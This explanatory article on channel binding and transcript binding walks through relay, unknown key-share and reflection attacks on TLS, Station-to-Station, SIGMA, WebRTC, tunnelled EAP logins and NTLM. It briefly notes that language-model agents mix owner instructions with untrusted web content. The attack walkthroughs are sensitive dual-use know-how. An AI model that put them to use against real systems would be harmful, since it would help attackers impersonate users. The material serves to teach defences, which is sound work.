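# Channel binding and transcript binding as defences against context-splicing attacks

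## Authentication, channels and transcripts

A context-splicing attack takes a message that is valid in one session and gets it accepted in another, where it means something its author never agreed to. For example, a customer answers a login challenge on a harmless-looking website, and the attacker who runs the site uses the answer to log in to the customer's bank account. Channel binding and transcript binding both defend against this. Channel binding puts a value that identifies one protected connection into the proof of identity. Transcript binding makes the proof cover the exact messages that the two parties exchanged. With either defence, the proof should fail if someone uses it in a different session.

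The best-known early case of this problem is Gavin Lowe's 1995 attack on the 1978 Needham–Schroeder protocol. Designers of network logins, web encryption and password-free sign-in have since made the same mistake. The problem now takes a new form in language-model agents, because an agent reads its owner's instructions and a stranger's web page through the same input.

### The cryptographic tools

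A nonce is a value that a protocol never repeats under the same key, used to show that a message is fresh. A hash function condenses data of any length into a short string of fixed length. Nobody can feasibly find two inputs with the same output or work back from an output to an input. A message authentication code (MAC) is a checksum that depends on a secret key. Two parties who share the key can compute it, but an outsider who alters the message cannot produce a matching one.

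A digital signature does a similar job with a pair of keys. The owner signs with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. A certificate is a statement, signed by a certificate authority, that a particular public key belongs to a particular name, such as a website's. The *Glossary* of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) warns that signatures protect authenticity and integrity but do not protect against replay. Someone can copy a signed message and send it elsewhere, and the signature will still be valid.

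The Diffie–Hellman exchange lets two parties agree on a secret over a line that others can read. Starting from a public number g, one party picks a secret x and sends g^x, and the other picks a secret y and sends g^y. Both work modulo a large number, so that an eavesdropper cannot feasibly recover x or y. Each then raises the number it received to the power of its own secret. Since (g^x)^y = (g^y)^x, they arrive at the same key. The exchange alone gives neither party any evidence of who is at the other end.

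In a challenge-response login, the verifier sends a nonce, and the party logging in computes a reply from the nonce and a secret, for example by signing the nonce. An attacker who recorded an earlier reply can't reuse it, because each login uses a new nonce. Car keys work this way, and so do the small calculators that some banks give customers.

### A TLS connection in outline

Most protected connections on the web use Transport Layer Security (TLS). *The Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol Version 1.3* (Rescorla, 2026) is the current specification, a light revision of the 2018 text. A connection starts with a handshake. The client sends a hello message with a nonce, the protocol versions and ciphers it supports and, usually, its half of a Diffie–Hellman exchange. The server answers with its own hello, containing its choices and its half of the exchange. Both sides then compute shared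 keys and encrypt everything that follows.

The server next sends its certificate and a signature over the handshake so far, made with the certificate's corresponding private key. It then sends a "finished" message, which is a MAC over the handshake. The client checks all of this and replies with its own finished message. The two sides then exchange application data, such as web pages and passwords.

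The protected connection that the handshake sets up is a channel. The ordered record of the handshake messages is its transcript, and a hash of that record is the transcript hash. The server's signature and both finished messages cover the transcript, so the checks fail if an attacker alters a hello message in transit. If the server rejects the client's first hello and asks for another, the rejected exchange stays in the transcript and is covered too.

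TLS always authenticates the server, but client authentication is optional. *Cryptographic Binding Should Not Be Optional* (Golaszewski, Sherman and colleagues, 2025) points out that most clients have no certificate to present. The server therefore usually learns who the client is only when the client runs a second protocol inside the encrypted channel, such as one based on a password, a code or a signed challenge. Rescorla leaves it to application designers to decide how to add security on top of TLS. The client then has proof of the server's identity from TLS, and the server has proof of the client's identity from a different protocol, but nothing so far connects the two proofs.

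### What the attacker can do

Cryptographers usually analyse protocols against the attacker described in *On the Security of Public Key Protocols* (Dolev and Yao, 1983). This attacker can read, stop, change or redirect any message on the network. The attacker is also a legitimate user, who can start a conversation with anyone and whom anyone may contact. On today's web, such an attacker can own a domain, hold a valid certificate for it and run a server that honest people visit, perhaps after following a link in an email. The attacker cannot break the cryptography, which rules out forging signatures or reading ciphertext without the key. Stolen keys and programming errors are a separate subject.

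This attacker is dangerous because they are entitled to take part in the protocol. Dolev, Even and Karp (1982) had already observed that a saboteur can start sessions just to use other people's responses. In Dolev and Yao's first example, a two-message protocol, Alice encrypts a secret M with Bob's public key and sends it with her name, unencrypted, in the sender field. Bob confirms receipt by encrypting M with the named sender's public key and returning it. The saboteur intercepts Alice's message, replaces her name with their own and passes it on. Bob follows the protocol and returns M encrypted with the saboteur's public key, so the saboteur can read it.

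The repair is to encrypt Alice's name together with M, so that Bob can detect a mismatched sender field. Dolev and Yao prove that this version is secure. Their attempt to improve it with another layer of encryption makes it breakable. In that version, Alice encrypts M alone, adds her name and encrypts the whole again, so the inner ciphertext no longer ties M to her name. The saboteur can then take Bob's reply, wrap pieces of it in their own messages, and get Alice to remove the layers in two new conversations.

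### Moving an answer between two sessions

The general pattern has three parties in a row and two channels between them:

client — left channel — intermediary — right channel — server

The client has a signing key, and the server knows the matching public key. The intermediary does not have the signing key and cannot forge a signature.

1. The client opens the left channel to the intermediary and asks to log in. The intermediary's certificate is genuine, and the client means to talk to the intermediary.
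2. The intermediary opens the right channel to the server and claims to be the client.
3. The server sends a fresh nonce N down the right channel as its challenge.
4. The intermediary sends the same N down the left channel, as if it were its own challenge.
5. The client signs N and returns the signature.
6. The intermediary forwards the signature to the server, which finds it correct and fresh and treats the right channel as the client's.

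Golaszewski and colleagues describe this attack with a bank as the server. Encryption does not prevent it, because the intermediary is an endpoint of both channels and can read everything in plaintext. The nonce stops an attacker from replaying an old answer, but here the attacker relays a new one. NIST does not class one-time codes that people type in by hand as phishing-resistant, because an impostor can likewise relay the code to the real site while it is still valid.

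A relay attack does not require a computer. *Protocols*, a chapter of Ross Anderson's textbook *Security Engineering*, repeats John Conway's remark that anyone can get at least a draw against a chess grandmaster by post, by playing two grandmasters at once, one as white and one as black, and copying the moves between the games. The chapter also tells of Cuban fighters that crossed South African air defences in the 1980s by relaying friend-or-foe challenges to a South African bomber elsewhere and sending back its answers. A former South African officer disputes the story and says the equipment did not yet use cryptography. The use of relays in car theft is better documented. Thieves hold one radio relay near the front door, close to the key in the hall, and another beside the car, and the car unlocks. Vehicle thefts in the UK rose by 56% in 2017, though relays account for only part of the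 increase.

In the radio challenge described in Anderson's chapter, a correct reply within 20 milliseconds proves only that someone who holds the key is within about 2,000 miles, given the speed of light. Similarly, the server in the diagram learns that the client exists, is online and has just signed N, but not that the client is at the other end of the right channel.

### Why separate proofs do not exclude this

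The attack can succeed even if TLS and the challenge-response login have each been proved secure separately. The TLS theorem guarantees to the client that the other end of its channel is the owner of the certificate. This holds during the attack, since the client is talking to the intermediary, as intended. The login theorem guarantees to the server that the holder of the client's key has just signed the challenge, which is also true. But the server also assumes that the signer is the party at the other end of its own channel, and neither theorem guarantees this.

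Separate proofs can also fail more directly, because each proof assumes that the keys appear only in the messages of the protocol under study. Kelsey, Schneier and Wagner (1998), in *Protocol Interactions and the Chosen Protocol Attack*, showed that an attacker can write a second protocol, very strong on its own, that uses the same keys and breaks the first. In Anderson's version, a pornographic website asks visitors to prove their age by signing a random number, which is in fact a dealer's request to authorise a purchase of gold coins.

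Groß and Mödersheim, in *Vertical Protocol Composition*, built a toy protocol that is secure alone but breaks when two parties run it inside a channel that the same protocol set up. A handshake message sent through the channel has the same shape as a different handshake message sent outside it. When the attacker swaps them, a party mistakes a long-term secret key for a session number and transmits it in the clear. One extra tag in the message stops the attack. Groß and Mödersheim also prove that stacks of protocols, even TLS inside TLS, are safe under certain conditions, including that both parties contribute fresh values to the keys and that messages with different meanings have formats that cannot be confused. They do not show that the conditions are necessary. A theorem of this kind shows only that stacking preserves the guarantees each protocol already had, so it does not supply the missing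 statement about who is at the end of the server's channel.

Such interference is a practical concern, though how often it occurs is harder to say. *Trust a Few* (2026) cites earlier work by Cremers that found such attacks to be common among published protocols that share keys. *Formal Security Analysis of Agent Protocol Composition* (2026) examines the protocols that language-model agents use to call tools and hand work to one another. It reports 30 counterexamples across eight combinations and 43 security checks, all at the boundary where one protocol's output becomes the next protocol's trusted input.

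### Binding and the four questions

Binding is a check that fails when the context changes. In the diagram, let L be a value that identifies the left channel and R a value that identifies the right one. The client signs the pair (N, L) instead of N alone. The server, which is connected only to the right channel, checks the signature against (N, R). If the client and server share one channel, both use the same value and the login succeeds. An intermediary makes L and R differ, so the check fails. The intermediary cannot turn a signature on (N, L) into one on (N, R), and the client never signs R because it takes the value from its own end of the connection.

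*On the Use of Channel Bindings to Secure Channels* (Williams, 2007) turned this idea into a general standard, with requirements for the channel-binding value and for the software that compares it. Four questions cover much of what can go wrong, and they apply equally to a TLS login and to an instruction in an agent's inbox.

A nonce ties an answer to a moment, a server's name ties it to a party, and a value drawn from one connection ties it to that connection. An attacker may change anything the binding leaves out. Williams therefore requires a value that identifies a single channel to cover the key exchange and any negotiation and authentication used to set up the channel.

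A channel value inside a signature protects against splicing only if the other side compares it with its own. The other side can't always do this. For example, if a company's proxy ends the client's TLS connection and opens a new one to the server, the server has no access to the channel that the client's value describes.

The standard requires that an intermediary should not easily be able to force one channel's value to match another's. Bank calculators show how an ordinary design choice can break this requirement. The banks Anderson describes ask for a code computed over only the last four digits of a new payee's account number, because customers make mistakes with longer numbers. Four digits allow 10,000 values, so many accounts share each one, and a code computed for one account also works for the others that share its last four digits.

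Channel binding stops an attacker only if the check is compulsory, because an attacker will otherwise arrange to log in without the binding. Williams requires authentication software to report a failed binding to the application, but only permits it to refuse the login. The GSS-API, the older programming interface from which the term "channel binding" comes, requires refusal. However, a compulsory check also locks out intermediaries that an organisation installed on purpose, such as a proxy that inspects traffic at the edge of its network, because the check cannot distinguish them from an attacker.

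## The Station-to-Station protocol and unknown key-share attacks

A relayed login attack begins after the channels are set up, but an attacker can cause similar confusion earlier, while two parties are still agreeing on a key. In an unknown key-share attack, two honest parties end up with the same secret key, but at least one of them is wrong about who else has it. The attacker never learns the key. Whitfield Diffie, Paul van Oorschot and Michael Wiener described the attack in 1992 and presented the Station-to-Station protocol (STS), which they designed to prevent it. Krawczyk (2003), in *SIGMA*, showed that STS does not always prevent the attack and explained what a sound design needs.

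### A signed exchange that names the wrong peer

The obvious way to add identities to a Diffie–Hellman exchange is for each party to sign the two public values:

1. Alice → Bob: g^x
2. Bob → Alice: g^y, "Bob", Bob's signature on (g^y, g^x)
3. Alice → Bob: "Alice", Alice's signature on (g^x, g^y)

Each signature covers the signer's own value, so that nobody can replace it, and the other party's value, so that nobody can reuse the signature in a later session.

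Suppose the modulus is 23 and g is 5, although real exchanges use numbers hundreds of digits long. Alice's secret is 6, so she sends 5^6 mod 23 = 8. Bob's secret is 15, so he sends 5^15 mod 23 = 19. Alice computes 19^6 mod 23 = 2 and Bob computes 8^15 mod 23 = 2, so they share the key 2.

Eve is a legitimate user with a signing key and certificate. She lets the first two messages pass and stops the third, which contains Alice's name and Alice's signature on (8, 19). She sends Bob her own name and her own signature on (8, 19) instead. She can sign this pair because both numbers crossed the network unencrypted. Bob checks the signature against Eve's genuine certificate and finds it valid. Alice and Bob now both have the key 2. Alice correctly believes that she shares it with Bob, but Bob believes that he shares it with Eve.

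Eve can't read or forge anything under this key, but she can still profit. Krawczyk repeats an example from the 1992 paper in which Bob is a bank and Alice is a customer. Alice sends the bank an electronic cheque or digital cash, encrypted and authenticated under the new key. The bank decrypts it, finds it authentic and credits Eve, because it has recorded Eve as the holder of that key. The theft works only if the bank relies on the key alone to identify the sender. If the payment also named Alice's account, the bank could notice the mismatch.

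### What Station-to-Station adds

STS keeps the three messages and encrypts the signatures under the key that the parties have just agreed on.

1. Alice picks a secret x and sends g^x.
2. Bob picks a secret y and computes the key K from g^x and y. He signs the two public values and encrypts the signature with K. He sends g^y, his certificate and the encrypted signature.
3. Alice computes K, decrypts Bob's signature and checks it with the public key in his certificate. She then sends her own certificate and her own signature, also encrypted with K. Bob decrypts and checks that signature in the same way.

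The encryption is meant to show that whoever sent the signature knows K. It stops the attack above because Eve would have to encrypt her own signature under K, which she does not have.

Krawczyk found a way around this that works wherever people can register a public key without proving that they hold the matching private key. Eve obtains a certificate that pairs her name with Alice's public key. She can't sign with that key, but she can replace Alice's certificate in the third message with her own and forward the encrypted signature unchanged. Bob decrypts the signature and checks it against the public key in Eve's certificate. Because that key is Alice's, the check succeeds, and Bob accepts the signature as Eve's. Not all certificate authorities require proof of possession of the private key, and people who exchange keys by hand or vouch for one another's keys often skip it.

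Encrypting the names too does not reliably help. Many ciphers combine the message with a secret stream of bits, so flipping a bit of the ciphertext flips the same bit of the message. Eve knows Alice's name and its position in the message, so she can flip the bits that turn it into her own name without knowing the key.

### The attack on the MAC variant

STS also has a variant, mentioned in the 1992 paper, for places where export controls ruled out strong encryption. Each party sends its signature in the clear, with a MAC of the signature under K. The attack using Eve's certificate for Alice's public key still works, because Eve can forward both the signature and the MAC unchanged. It works even though a MAC is better evidence than encryption that the sender knows a key.

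Simon Blake-Wilson and Alfred Menezes published an attack in 1999 that succeeds even if the certificate authority demands proof of possession. They also described it in a patent application, *Method for preventing key share attacks* (2001). Given Alice's signature on a message, Eve must be able to construct a new key pair under which the same signature is also valid for that message. Blake-Wilson and Menezes call this property duplicate-signature key selection. Eve must also get a certificate for the new key while Bob is still waiting for the third message. Blake-Wilson and Menezes consider this plausible where the authority works online and network delays are normal.

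Eve intercepts the third message, creates a key pair whose public key verifies Alice's signature, and has that public key certified. She then sends Bob the original signature and MAC with her new certificate. Because she holds the private key, she passes any test that she possesses it.

RSA, a common signature scheme, allows this if users may choose their own public exponent. An RSA signature on a message M is hash(M)^d modulo a public number, where d is the private exponent. Krawczyk explains that Eve chooses her modulus as the product of two primes p and q for which p − 1 and q − 1 have only small factors, which makes it easy to solve for an unknown exponent. She finds the d for which hash(M)^d equals Alice's signature, then computes the matching public exponent. The usual definition of a secure signature rules out forgery under Alice's key, but it does not rule out finding a different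 key that fits a signature Alice has already made. Krawczyk calls the full practicality of the attack debatable, but the attack still rules out any proof that the MAC variant is secure with every sound signature scheme.

Adding the signer's own name to the signed data does not stop Eve, because she can choose a key under which Alice's signature is valid for a message containing Eve's name. The encrypted version of STS resists this attack because Eve never sees Alice's signature.

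Blake-Wilson and Menezes add that an unknown key-share attack does not contradict one standard definition of an authenticated key exchange. Under that definition, Bob is guaranteed that only his intended peer can learn the key, provided that peer is honest. In the attack, his intended peer is Eve, so the guarantee does not apply. They also consider the attack more serious in a protocol that confirms the key, as STS does, because applications then have no apparent reason to check further. In their example, a bank branch exchanges keys with an account holder and deposits money into the account listed in that person's certificate. Because the branch does no further authentication, the attack diverts the money to Eve.

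### Putting the names in

Blake-Wilson and Menezes prefer a remedy in which each party signs the message number and the names of the sender and intended recipient, along with the exponentials. Alice gives her name in the first message. Bob then signs (2, Bob, Alice, g^y, g^x), and Alice signs (3, Alice, Bob, g^x, g^y). If Eve replaces Alice's name with her own in the first message, Bob's signature names Eve as the recipient, and Alice rejects it. If Eve leaves Alice's name in place, Bob expects Alice and rejects Eve's certificate.

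Blake-Wilson and Menezes also suggested computing the key from the names as well as the Diffie–Hellman secret. Alice would then derive her key from "Alice, Bob" and Bob his from "Eve, Bob", so the keys would differ and the MACs would fail. They liked this less because cryptographers had not yet studied key-derivation functions closely. According to *Split keys for station-to-station (STS) protocols*, Jackson and colleagues have since analysed this version with the Tamarin Prover, a program that checks protocols.

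A protocol from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) is a minimal version of this idea, in which each party signs the two public values and the recipient's name. Krawczyk points out that if the parties sign their own names instead, the original attack works again, because Eve can sign her own name just as Alice can sign hers.

Lowe's attack on the Needham–Schroeder public-key protocol exploits the same fault in a protocol that uses encryption instead of signatures. Leaving out the steps that fetch public keys, the protocol has three messages:

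1. Alice → Bob: Alice's nonce and her name, encrypted for Bob
2. Bob → Alice: Alice's nonce and Bob's nonce, encrypted for Alice
3. Alice → Bob: Bob's nonce, encrypted for Bob

Each party takes the return of its nonce as proof that the other could decrypt the message. The two nonces can then serve as a shared secret.

The attack begins when Alice starts an ordinary conversation with Eve. Eve decrypts Alice's first message, encrypts its contents for Bob and sends them to him as if she were Alice. Bob answers with Alice's nonce and his own, encrypted for Alice. Eve cannot read this answer, so she forwards it to Alice. Alice finds her own nonce inside, assumes the message is Eve's reply and returns Bob's nonce, encrypted for Eve. Eve now knows both nonces. She encrypts Bob's nonce for Bob and sends it to him, and he concludes that he is talking to Alice.

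This is worse than an unknown key-share attack, since Eve learns the secrets and can then send Bob orders in Alice's name. Lowe's repair adds Bob's name to the second message. Alice expects a reply from Eve, so she stops when she finds Bob's name in it. Bob's message was already encrypted so that only Alice could read it, but she couldn't tell who had written it. A signed key exchange has the opposite problem, because a signature shows who wrote a message but not who it was for.

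### SIGMA: a signature and a MAC

Signing the recipient's name has two drawbacks. Each party must know the other's name before it can sign, so neither can withhold its own name until the other has proved its identity. The signatures also leave lasting evidence that they communicated. The group designing IPsec, which encrypts internet traffic between machines, wanted to be able to hide identities.

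One of its early candidates, Photuris, had each party sign the Diffie–Hellman key along with the public values. This looks like proof that the signer knows the key. With RSA, however, anyone can use Alice's public key to undo her signature and recover the hash she signed. Eve can then sign the same hash with her own ordinary key, without ever learning the secret that went into it. Krawczyk reported this to the group in 1995 and proposed what became SIGMA, short for "sign and MAC":

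1. Alice → Bob: g^x
2. Bob → Alice: g^y, "Bob", Bob's signature on both public values, MAC of "Bob"
3. Alice → Bob: "Alice", Alice's signature on both public values, MAC of "Alice"

The parties derive the MAC key from the Diffie–Hellman secret, separately from the key that will protect their traffic.

The signature alone is not enough because it covers only public numbers. Eve's signature on (8, 19) is genuine, but it shows only that she has seen the two values. To claim Alice's end of the exchange as her own, she must now also send Bob a MAC of the name "Eve". She can't compute this MAC, because only Alice and Bob can derive the MAC key, and she can't reuse Alice's MAC, because it covers the name "Alice". Registering Alice's public key under Eve's name or building a new key to fit Alice's signature doesn't help either, since neither produces a MAC of "Eve".

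The MAC alone would not be enough either, because without signatures Eve could replace both public values with her own, agree on one key with Alice and another with Bob, and compute valid MACs under both keys.

STS with a MAC uses nearly the same components as SIGMA, but its MAC covers the signature. This proves that someone knows the key but does not establish who. In SIGMA, an honest party computes the MAC only over its own name, which binds the key to that name. Since neither party needs the other's name to do this, one can withhold its identity until the other has proved its own, and both can encrypt their names to hide them from eavesdroppers.

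Symmetry between the two sides can still allow a reflection attack. In a four-message version of SIGMA, an attacker can send each of Alice's messages back to her, and she will complete the exchange if she accepts her own identity as her peer's. Krawczyk's defence is to put a different tag in each party's MAC or to use a different MAC key in each direction. A companion paper proves the design secure with such a defence in place. IPsec adopted SIGMA for its key exchange. The TLS 1.3 handshake, in which the signature covers the whole transcript, is also effectively SIGMA, according to slides entitled *TLS 1.3*.

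### Borrowed fingerprints in internet calls

The mistake has recurred in newer systems. Miculan and Vitacolonna used the automated verifier ProVerif to find an unknown key-share attack in how MTProto 2.0, Telegram's messaging protocol, replaces old keys. *Unknown Key-Share Attacks on Uses of TLS with the Session Description Protocol* (Thomson and Rescorla, 2021) explains how WebRTC, the standard for calls between web browsers, had the problem at the boundary between two protocols.

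Two browsers exchange descriptions of the call through a signalling service. Each description contains a fingerprint, a hash of the certificate that the sender will use. The browsers then set up an encrypted connection with a variant of TLS and check that the certificates match the fingerprints. An identity provider can vouch that a fingerprint belongs to a named person, but it does not have to check that this person holds the matching private key. The same missing check let Eve register Alice's public key.

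In Thomson and Rescorla's example, the attacker, Mallory, controls the signalling service. She obtains a statement that ties her own name to the fingerprint of another user, Patsy. She uses that statement to offer Norma a call with "Mallory", and uses Norma's real details to offer Patsy a call with Norma. She then lets the two connect directly. Every fingerprint matches, and Patsy correctly believes that she is talking to Norma, but Norma thinks she is talking to Mallory. Mallory can't hear the call, but Norma may tell Patsy something meant for Mallory, or Patsy may misread what she hears.

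The handshake covered the certificates but not the identity statements that linked them to people. Thomson and Rescorla's solution, which they credit to SIGMA, is for each party to include a hash of its own identity statement in the handshake, so that the "finished" message covers the hash too. Norma then receives a hash that does not match Mallory's statement, and her browser must end the connection. If the other side's software is too old to send a hash, her browser may still accept the call, so the attack remains possible against people with such software.

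A similar attack works on calls that use fingerprints without identity statements. Norma must place two calls at almost the same moment with the same certificate, one to Mallory and one to Patsy, and Mallory must be on the network path between the victims and cross-connect the calls. Thomson and Rescorla call these conditions "somewhat implausible". Their defence puts a unique identifier for each call into the handshake, tying the connection to one signalling session. The defence fails if the attacker can rewrite the identifiers during signalling.

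These checks can also block legitimate calls that a controller sets up between two other parties, which can look much like the attack to the endpoints. Thomson and Rescorla say such calls can still work if the controller forwards the call descriptions without changing the identities, fingerprints or session identifiers.

### Selfie: a reflected handshake in TLS 1.3

TLS 1.3 also lets two machines authenticate each other without certificates, using a pre-shared key, which is a secret their operators installed beforehand. Each machine assumes that a message that verifies under this key came from the other holder. In *Selfie*, Drucker and Gueron showed how this assumption fails in networks where every machine acts as both client and server.

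Alice opens a connection to Bob. The attacker sends Alice's hello message back to Alice's own server, which holds the same key as her client and answers correctly. The attacker returns that answer to the client, and the handshake succeeds. The client treats the connection as one to Bob, although Bob took no part. The attacker never learns the key. If Alice were sending Bob a backup, she could end up storing the only copy on her own machine. Drucker and Gueron demonstrated the attack on OpenSSL, a widely used TLS library, with a virtual network switch that returned each packet to its sender.

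The handshake was bound to a key, but the key did not identify which machine was the client and which was the server. Drucker and Gueron call this a vulnerability in TLS 1.3 and trace it to a gap in the assumptions behind the protocol's security proofs. Benjamin and Wood (2022), in *Importing External Pre-Shared Keys (PSKs) for TLS 1.3*, instead describe it as a misuse of the pre-shared key, since TLS assumes that only one client and one server know each key. If a larger group shares the key, TLS proves only that the peer is a member of the group, possibly the machine itself. Either way, an operator who gives one key to machines that play both roles needs an extra safeguard.

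Benjamin and Wood offer two defences. The machines can tell each other their roles over the connection after the handshake, or they can derive a separate key for each pairing from the shared key, using a context that contains the client's identity and the server's identity in fixed positions. With the second defence, Alice's client uses a key for "client Alice, server Bob". If an attacker reflects her hello back to her, her own server computes a different context and the handshake fails. Anyone watching the network can read the context, so applications should not put sensitive information in it unless they protect it separately. Deriving separate keys also can't protect the machines from one another, because they all still hold the original key and any of them could impersonate any other.

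## Relayed logins in EAP tunnels and Windows networks

An unknown key-share attack exploits a gap within one protocol, but many logins combine two protocols, an old one that identifies the user and a newer one that encrypts the connection. In *Man-in-the-Middle in Tunnelled Authentication Protocols*, Asokan, Niemi and Nyberg (2002) showed that running the old protocol inside the newer one can let an attacker log in as someone else, even if each is secure on its own. Asokan calls the flaw "rather obvious" in *Man-in-the-middle attacks in tunneled authentication protocols*, although many existing and proposed protocols had it. Windows networks have a similar weakness, which attackers often exploit.

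### A phone login inside a Wi-Fi tunnel

The Extensible Authentication Protocol (EAP) is a framework that carries many login methods, from passwords to SIM cards, between a device joining a network and the server that controls access. Some of these methods lack features that wireless networks need, such as session keys, proof of the network's identity or a way to hide the user's name. Issuing new credentials to every user is expensive, so designers kept the old methods and ran them inside a TLS tunnel. In Protected EAP (PEAP), the server proves its identity with a certificate while setting up the tunnel, and the user then logs in through the tunnel.

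Asokan, Nyberg and Niemi (2003), in *Man-in-the-middle in Tunnelled Authentication*, worked through an example with Authentication and Key Agreement (AKA), the login that mobile phones use. A SIM card and its home operator share a secret key and each keep a counter. The operator issues a random challenge and a token that shows the challenge is genuine and new. The SIM card checks the token and computes a response, and both sides derive session keys from the challenge and the shared secret. The attack on PEAP with AKA inside it goes as follows:

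1. The attacker opens a PEAP tunnel to the network's login server. The server presents its certificate, but the attacker does not have to prove anything yet.
2. The server asks through the tunnel who is logging in. The attacker poses as a mobile network to the victim's phone, asks for its subscriber number and passes the number on.
3. The server obtains a challenge and token from the victim's home operator and sends them through the tunnel.
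4. The attacker decrypts them and sends them to the phone, outside any tunnel.
5. The phone finds the token genuine and fresh, and returns the correct response.
6. The attacker sends the response through the tunnel, and the server accepts it.

The server then derives the key for the Wi-Fi connection from the tunnel's secret, which the attacker knows, so the attacker now has a working connection in the victim's name.

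As in the relayed bank login, both protocols' guarantees still hold, but nothing ties the SIM card's response to the tunnel that carried it. AKA runs the same way inside and outside a tunnel, so its response is valid in both cases.

AKA would have been safer without the tunnel. The phone and the server both hold AKA's session keys, which the attacker never learns. If the network had encrypted the connection with those keys, an attacker who relayed the login could not have used the connection. PEAP discarded AKA's keys and used the tunnel's instead. Asokan and colleagues therefore called tunnelling a step backwards for login protocols that were already well designed.

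### What the attack needs

Puthenkulam, Lortz and colleagues (2003), in *The Compound Authentication Binding Problem*, list four conditions, all of them necessary:

- The client uses the same credentials inside and outside the tunnel.
- The attacker can pose as a client to the server and as a network to the client at the same time.
- The server has no way to check that the inner login comes from the other end of the tunnel.
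- The tunnel's keys protect the connection after the login, and the inner login's keys do not.

Removing any one of these conditions stops the attack, but some are hard to remove. An organisation can issue separate credentials for use inside the tunnel, or forbid logins outside it. This works with every login method, but users have more credentials to manage, and clients and servers have to change their rules together. Puthenkulam and colleagues remark that stopping an attacker from playing both roles might be possible "under the watchful eyes of law enforcement", but nobody can realistically do this because the equipment for a fake Wi-Fi access point is cheap.

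Another option is to make the client prove its identity while setting up the tunnel, for example with a certificate. This works, but Asokan and colleagues point out that a client able to do so would not need the inner login. A key shared by a whole group is not enough because it proves only membership, as with the shared TLS keys in the Selfie attack. Some virtual private networks (VPNs) gave all their users one key for the tunnel and then asked each user for a password-based response, so any user could relay another's response.

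The work had a hostile reception at a security workshop in 2003. In *Real-world (Cyber)Security with Kaisa Nyberg*, Asokan recalls one participant complaining about people "just generating garbage protocols" and accusing the speakers of advocating their use. Asokan and colleagues thought that reusing credentials and protocols was unavoidable in practice. They also blamed frameworks like EAP, because a designer who plugs in a login method cannot see whether it produces keys or authenticates both sides. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which standardises internet protocols, later added channel binding to the second version of IPsec's key exchange.

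### Mixing the two keys

The general repair is cryptographic binding, in which the client and server prove that they know both the tunnel's secret and the inner login's key. This is a form of compound authentication, which guarantees that the same peer took part in several protocols run together. In the design by Puthenkulam and colleagues, the server starts the check after the inner login has succeeded. Let T be a secret from the tunnel and I the key from the inner login. Each side computes a compound key

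K = PRF(T, label, I)

where PRF is a pseudorandom function, whose output looks random to anyone who lacks the key. The server sends a nonce and a MAC, using a MAC key derived from K and the nonce. The client checks the MAC and replies with its own nonce and a MAC under a second key, derived from K and both nonces. If either check fails, the login fails.

In the attack on PEAP, the attacker knows T but not I, and the victim knows only I because the victim's phone has no tunnel to the server. Only the server knows both, so the attacker can't compute the client's MAC or get it from the victim. Even if the victim opens a tunnel to the attacker, that tunnel normally has a different secret, so the victim's MAC doesn't match the one the server expects.

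A simpler design would skip the MACs and encrypt the connection with a key derived from K, so that the attacker could not read or send anything useful. Puthenkulam and colleagues consider this insufficient by itself, because the server would record a successful login that never took place, and the client would notice the attack only when it failed to decrypt incoming data.

The current standard for this kind of login is DeKok (2026), in *Tunnel Extensible Authentication Protocol (TEAP) Version 1*. TEAP can run several inner logins in a row, for example one for the computer and one for its user, and it chains their keys together. The chain starts from S₀, a secret that both sides derive from the tunnel with a TLS exporter, a function that produces a fresh secret from one connection for an application to use. After inner login number j, which yields the key Iⱼ, each side computes 60 bytes:

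PRF(Sⱼ₋₁, "Inner Methods Compound Keys", Iⱼ)

The first 40 bytes become Sⱼ, which feeds into the next round, and the last 20 bytes become the key for this round's MAC. The MAC also covers the protocol version and some optional data the two sides exchanged before the tunnel existed, so an attacker who altered either would cause a mismatch.

### Where EAP binding falls short

Many old login methods, including plain passwords, one-time codes and several challenge-response methods, produce no key. They only let the server check whether the user gave the right answer. For these methods, TEAP sets I to 32 zero bytes, which the attacker also knows. The MAC then proves only knowledge of T, which the attacker has. Binding therefore can't protect the methods for which designers most wanted a tunnel.

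DeKok recommends using a method that produces no key only together with one that does, and running the one that produces a key first. For example, a company laptop could log in with its own certificate before its user enters a password. If an attacker sits between the laptop and the server, the first MAC check fails before the laptop sends the password. An organisation that does not combine methods this way needs separate credentials or a rule against logins outside the tunnel. The server must also refuse clients that do not support binding, because an attacker can pretend to be one.

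Binding also works only if every tunnel has a different secret. In older versions of TLS, the client could choose the secret alone and send it to the server encrypted. A malicious server could then set up a second tunnel to an honest server with the same secret, and a later attack on TLS exploited this weakness. Diffie–Hellman tunnels resist this simple version of the attack because both sides contribute to the secret. The 2010 conference paper *An inconvenient truth about tunneled authentications* found that most tunnelled logins, including widely used ones such as PEAP, were still open to relay attacks despite binding.

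The check can also protect the server without protecting the client. After a normal EAP login, the login server sends the inner key to the device that provides the service, such as a Wi-Fi access point, to encrypt its traffic with the client. Hartman, Wasserman and Zhang (2013), in *Extensible Authentication Protocol (EAP) Mutual Cryptographic Binding*, describe a company in which an attacker has taken over a print server. When a user tries to connect to a financial application, the print server intercepts the connection and offers a tunnel. It forwards the inner login to the company's login server as an ordinary login to the print server. The login server approves it and sends the print server the inner key. The print server now knows both the tunnel key and the inner key, so it can compute a valid MAC and convince the user that it is the financial application.

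The user's computer could prevent this by checking the certificate at the start of the tunnel. Hartman and colleagues explain that this often fails in practice because a login server has no obvious name for the computer to look for in the certificate, and many clients make it easy to switch the check off. Their preferred repair uses a second key from the inner login, the extended master session key. The login server does not give this key to the devices that provide the service, so the print server would not have it.

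TEAP includes this stronger binding, but few products use it reliably. DeKok reports that the best-known client ignores the stronger MAC and that each server maker computed it differently, which they discovered only after their products had been on sale for years. The 2026 standard documents what the products do, because changing the rules would have made some of them incompatible. DeKok acknowledges that some of these accidental behaviours could weaken security and that nobody has analysed the effects. If the client does not verify the server and the inner login has no second key, only a new version of TEAP can fix the weakness.

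### NTLM relay

Windows has its own login protocol, NTLM, which is more than three decades old. When a client connects to a service, the service sends a challenge, and the client computes a response using a hash of the user's password as the key. Like AKA in the Wi-Fi example, NTLM works both inside and outside TLS. Many services on a company network also accept NTLM logins from the same user with the same password.

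In an NTLM relay attack, the attacker gets a victim's computer to log in to a machine the attacker controls, then relays the challenge and response between the victim and a real server. The attacker needs neither the password nor its hash. The real server can be a directory, mail, web, file or database server, and the attacker gains the victim's permissions on it.

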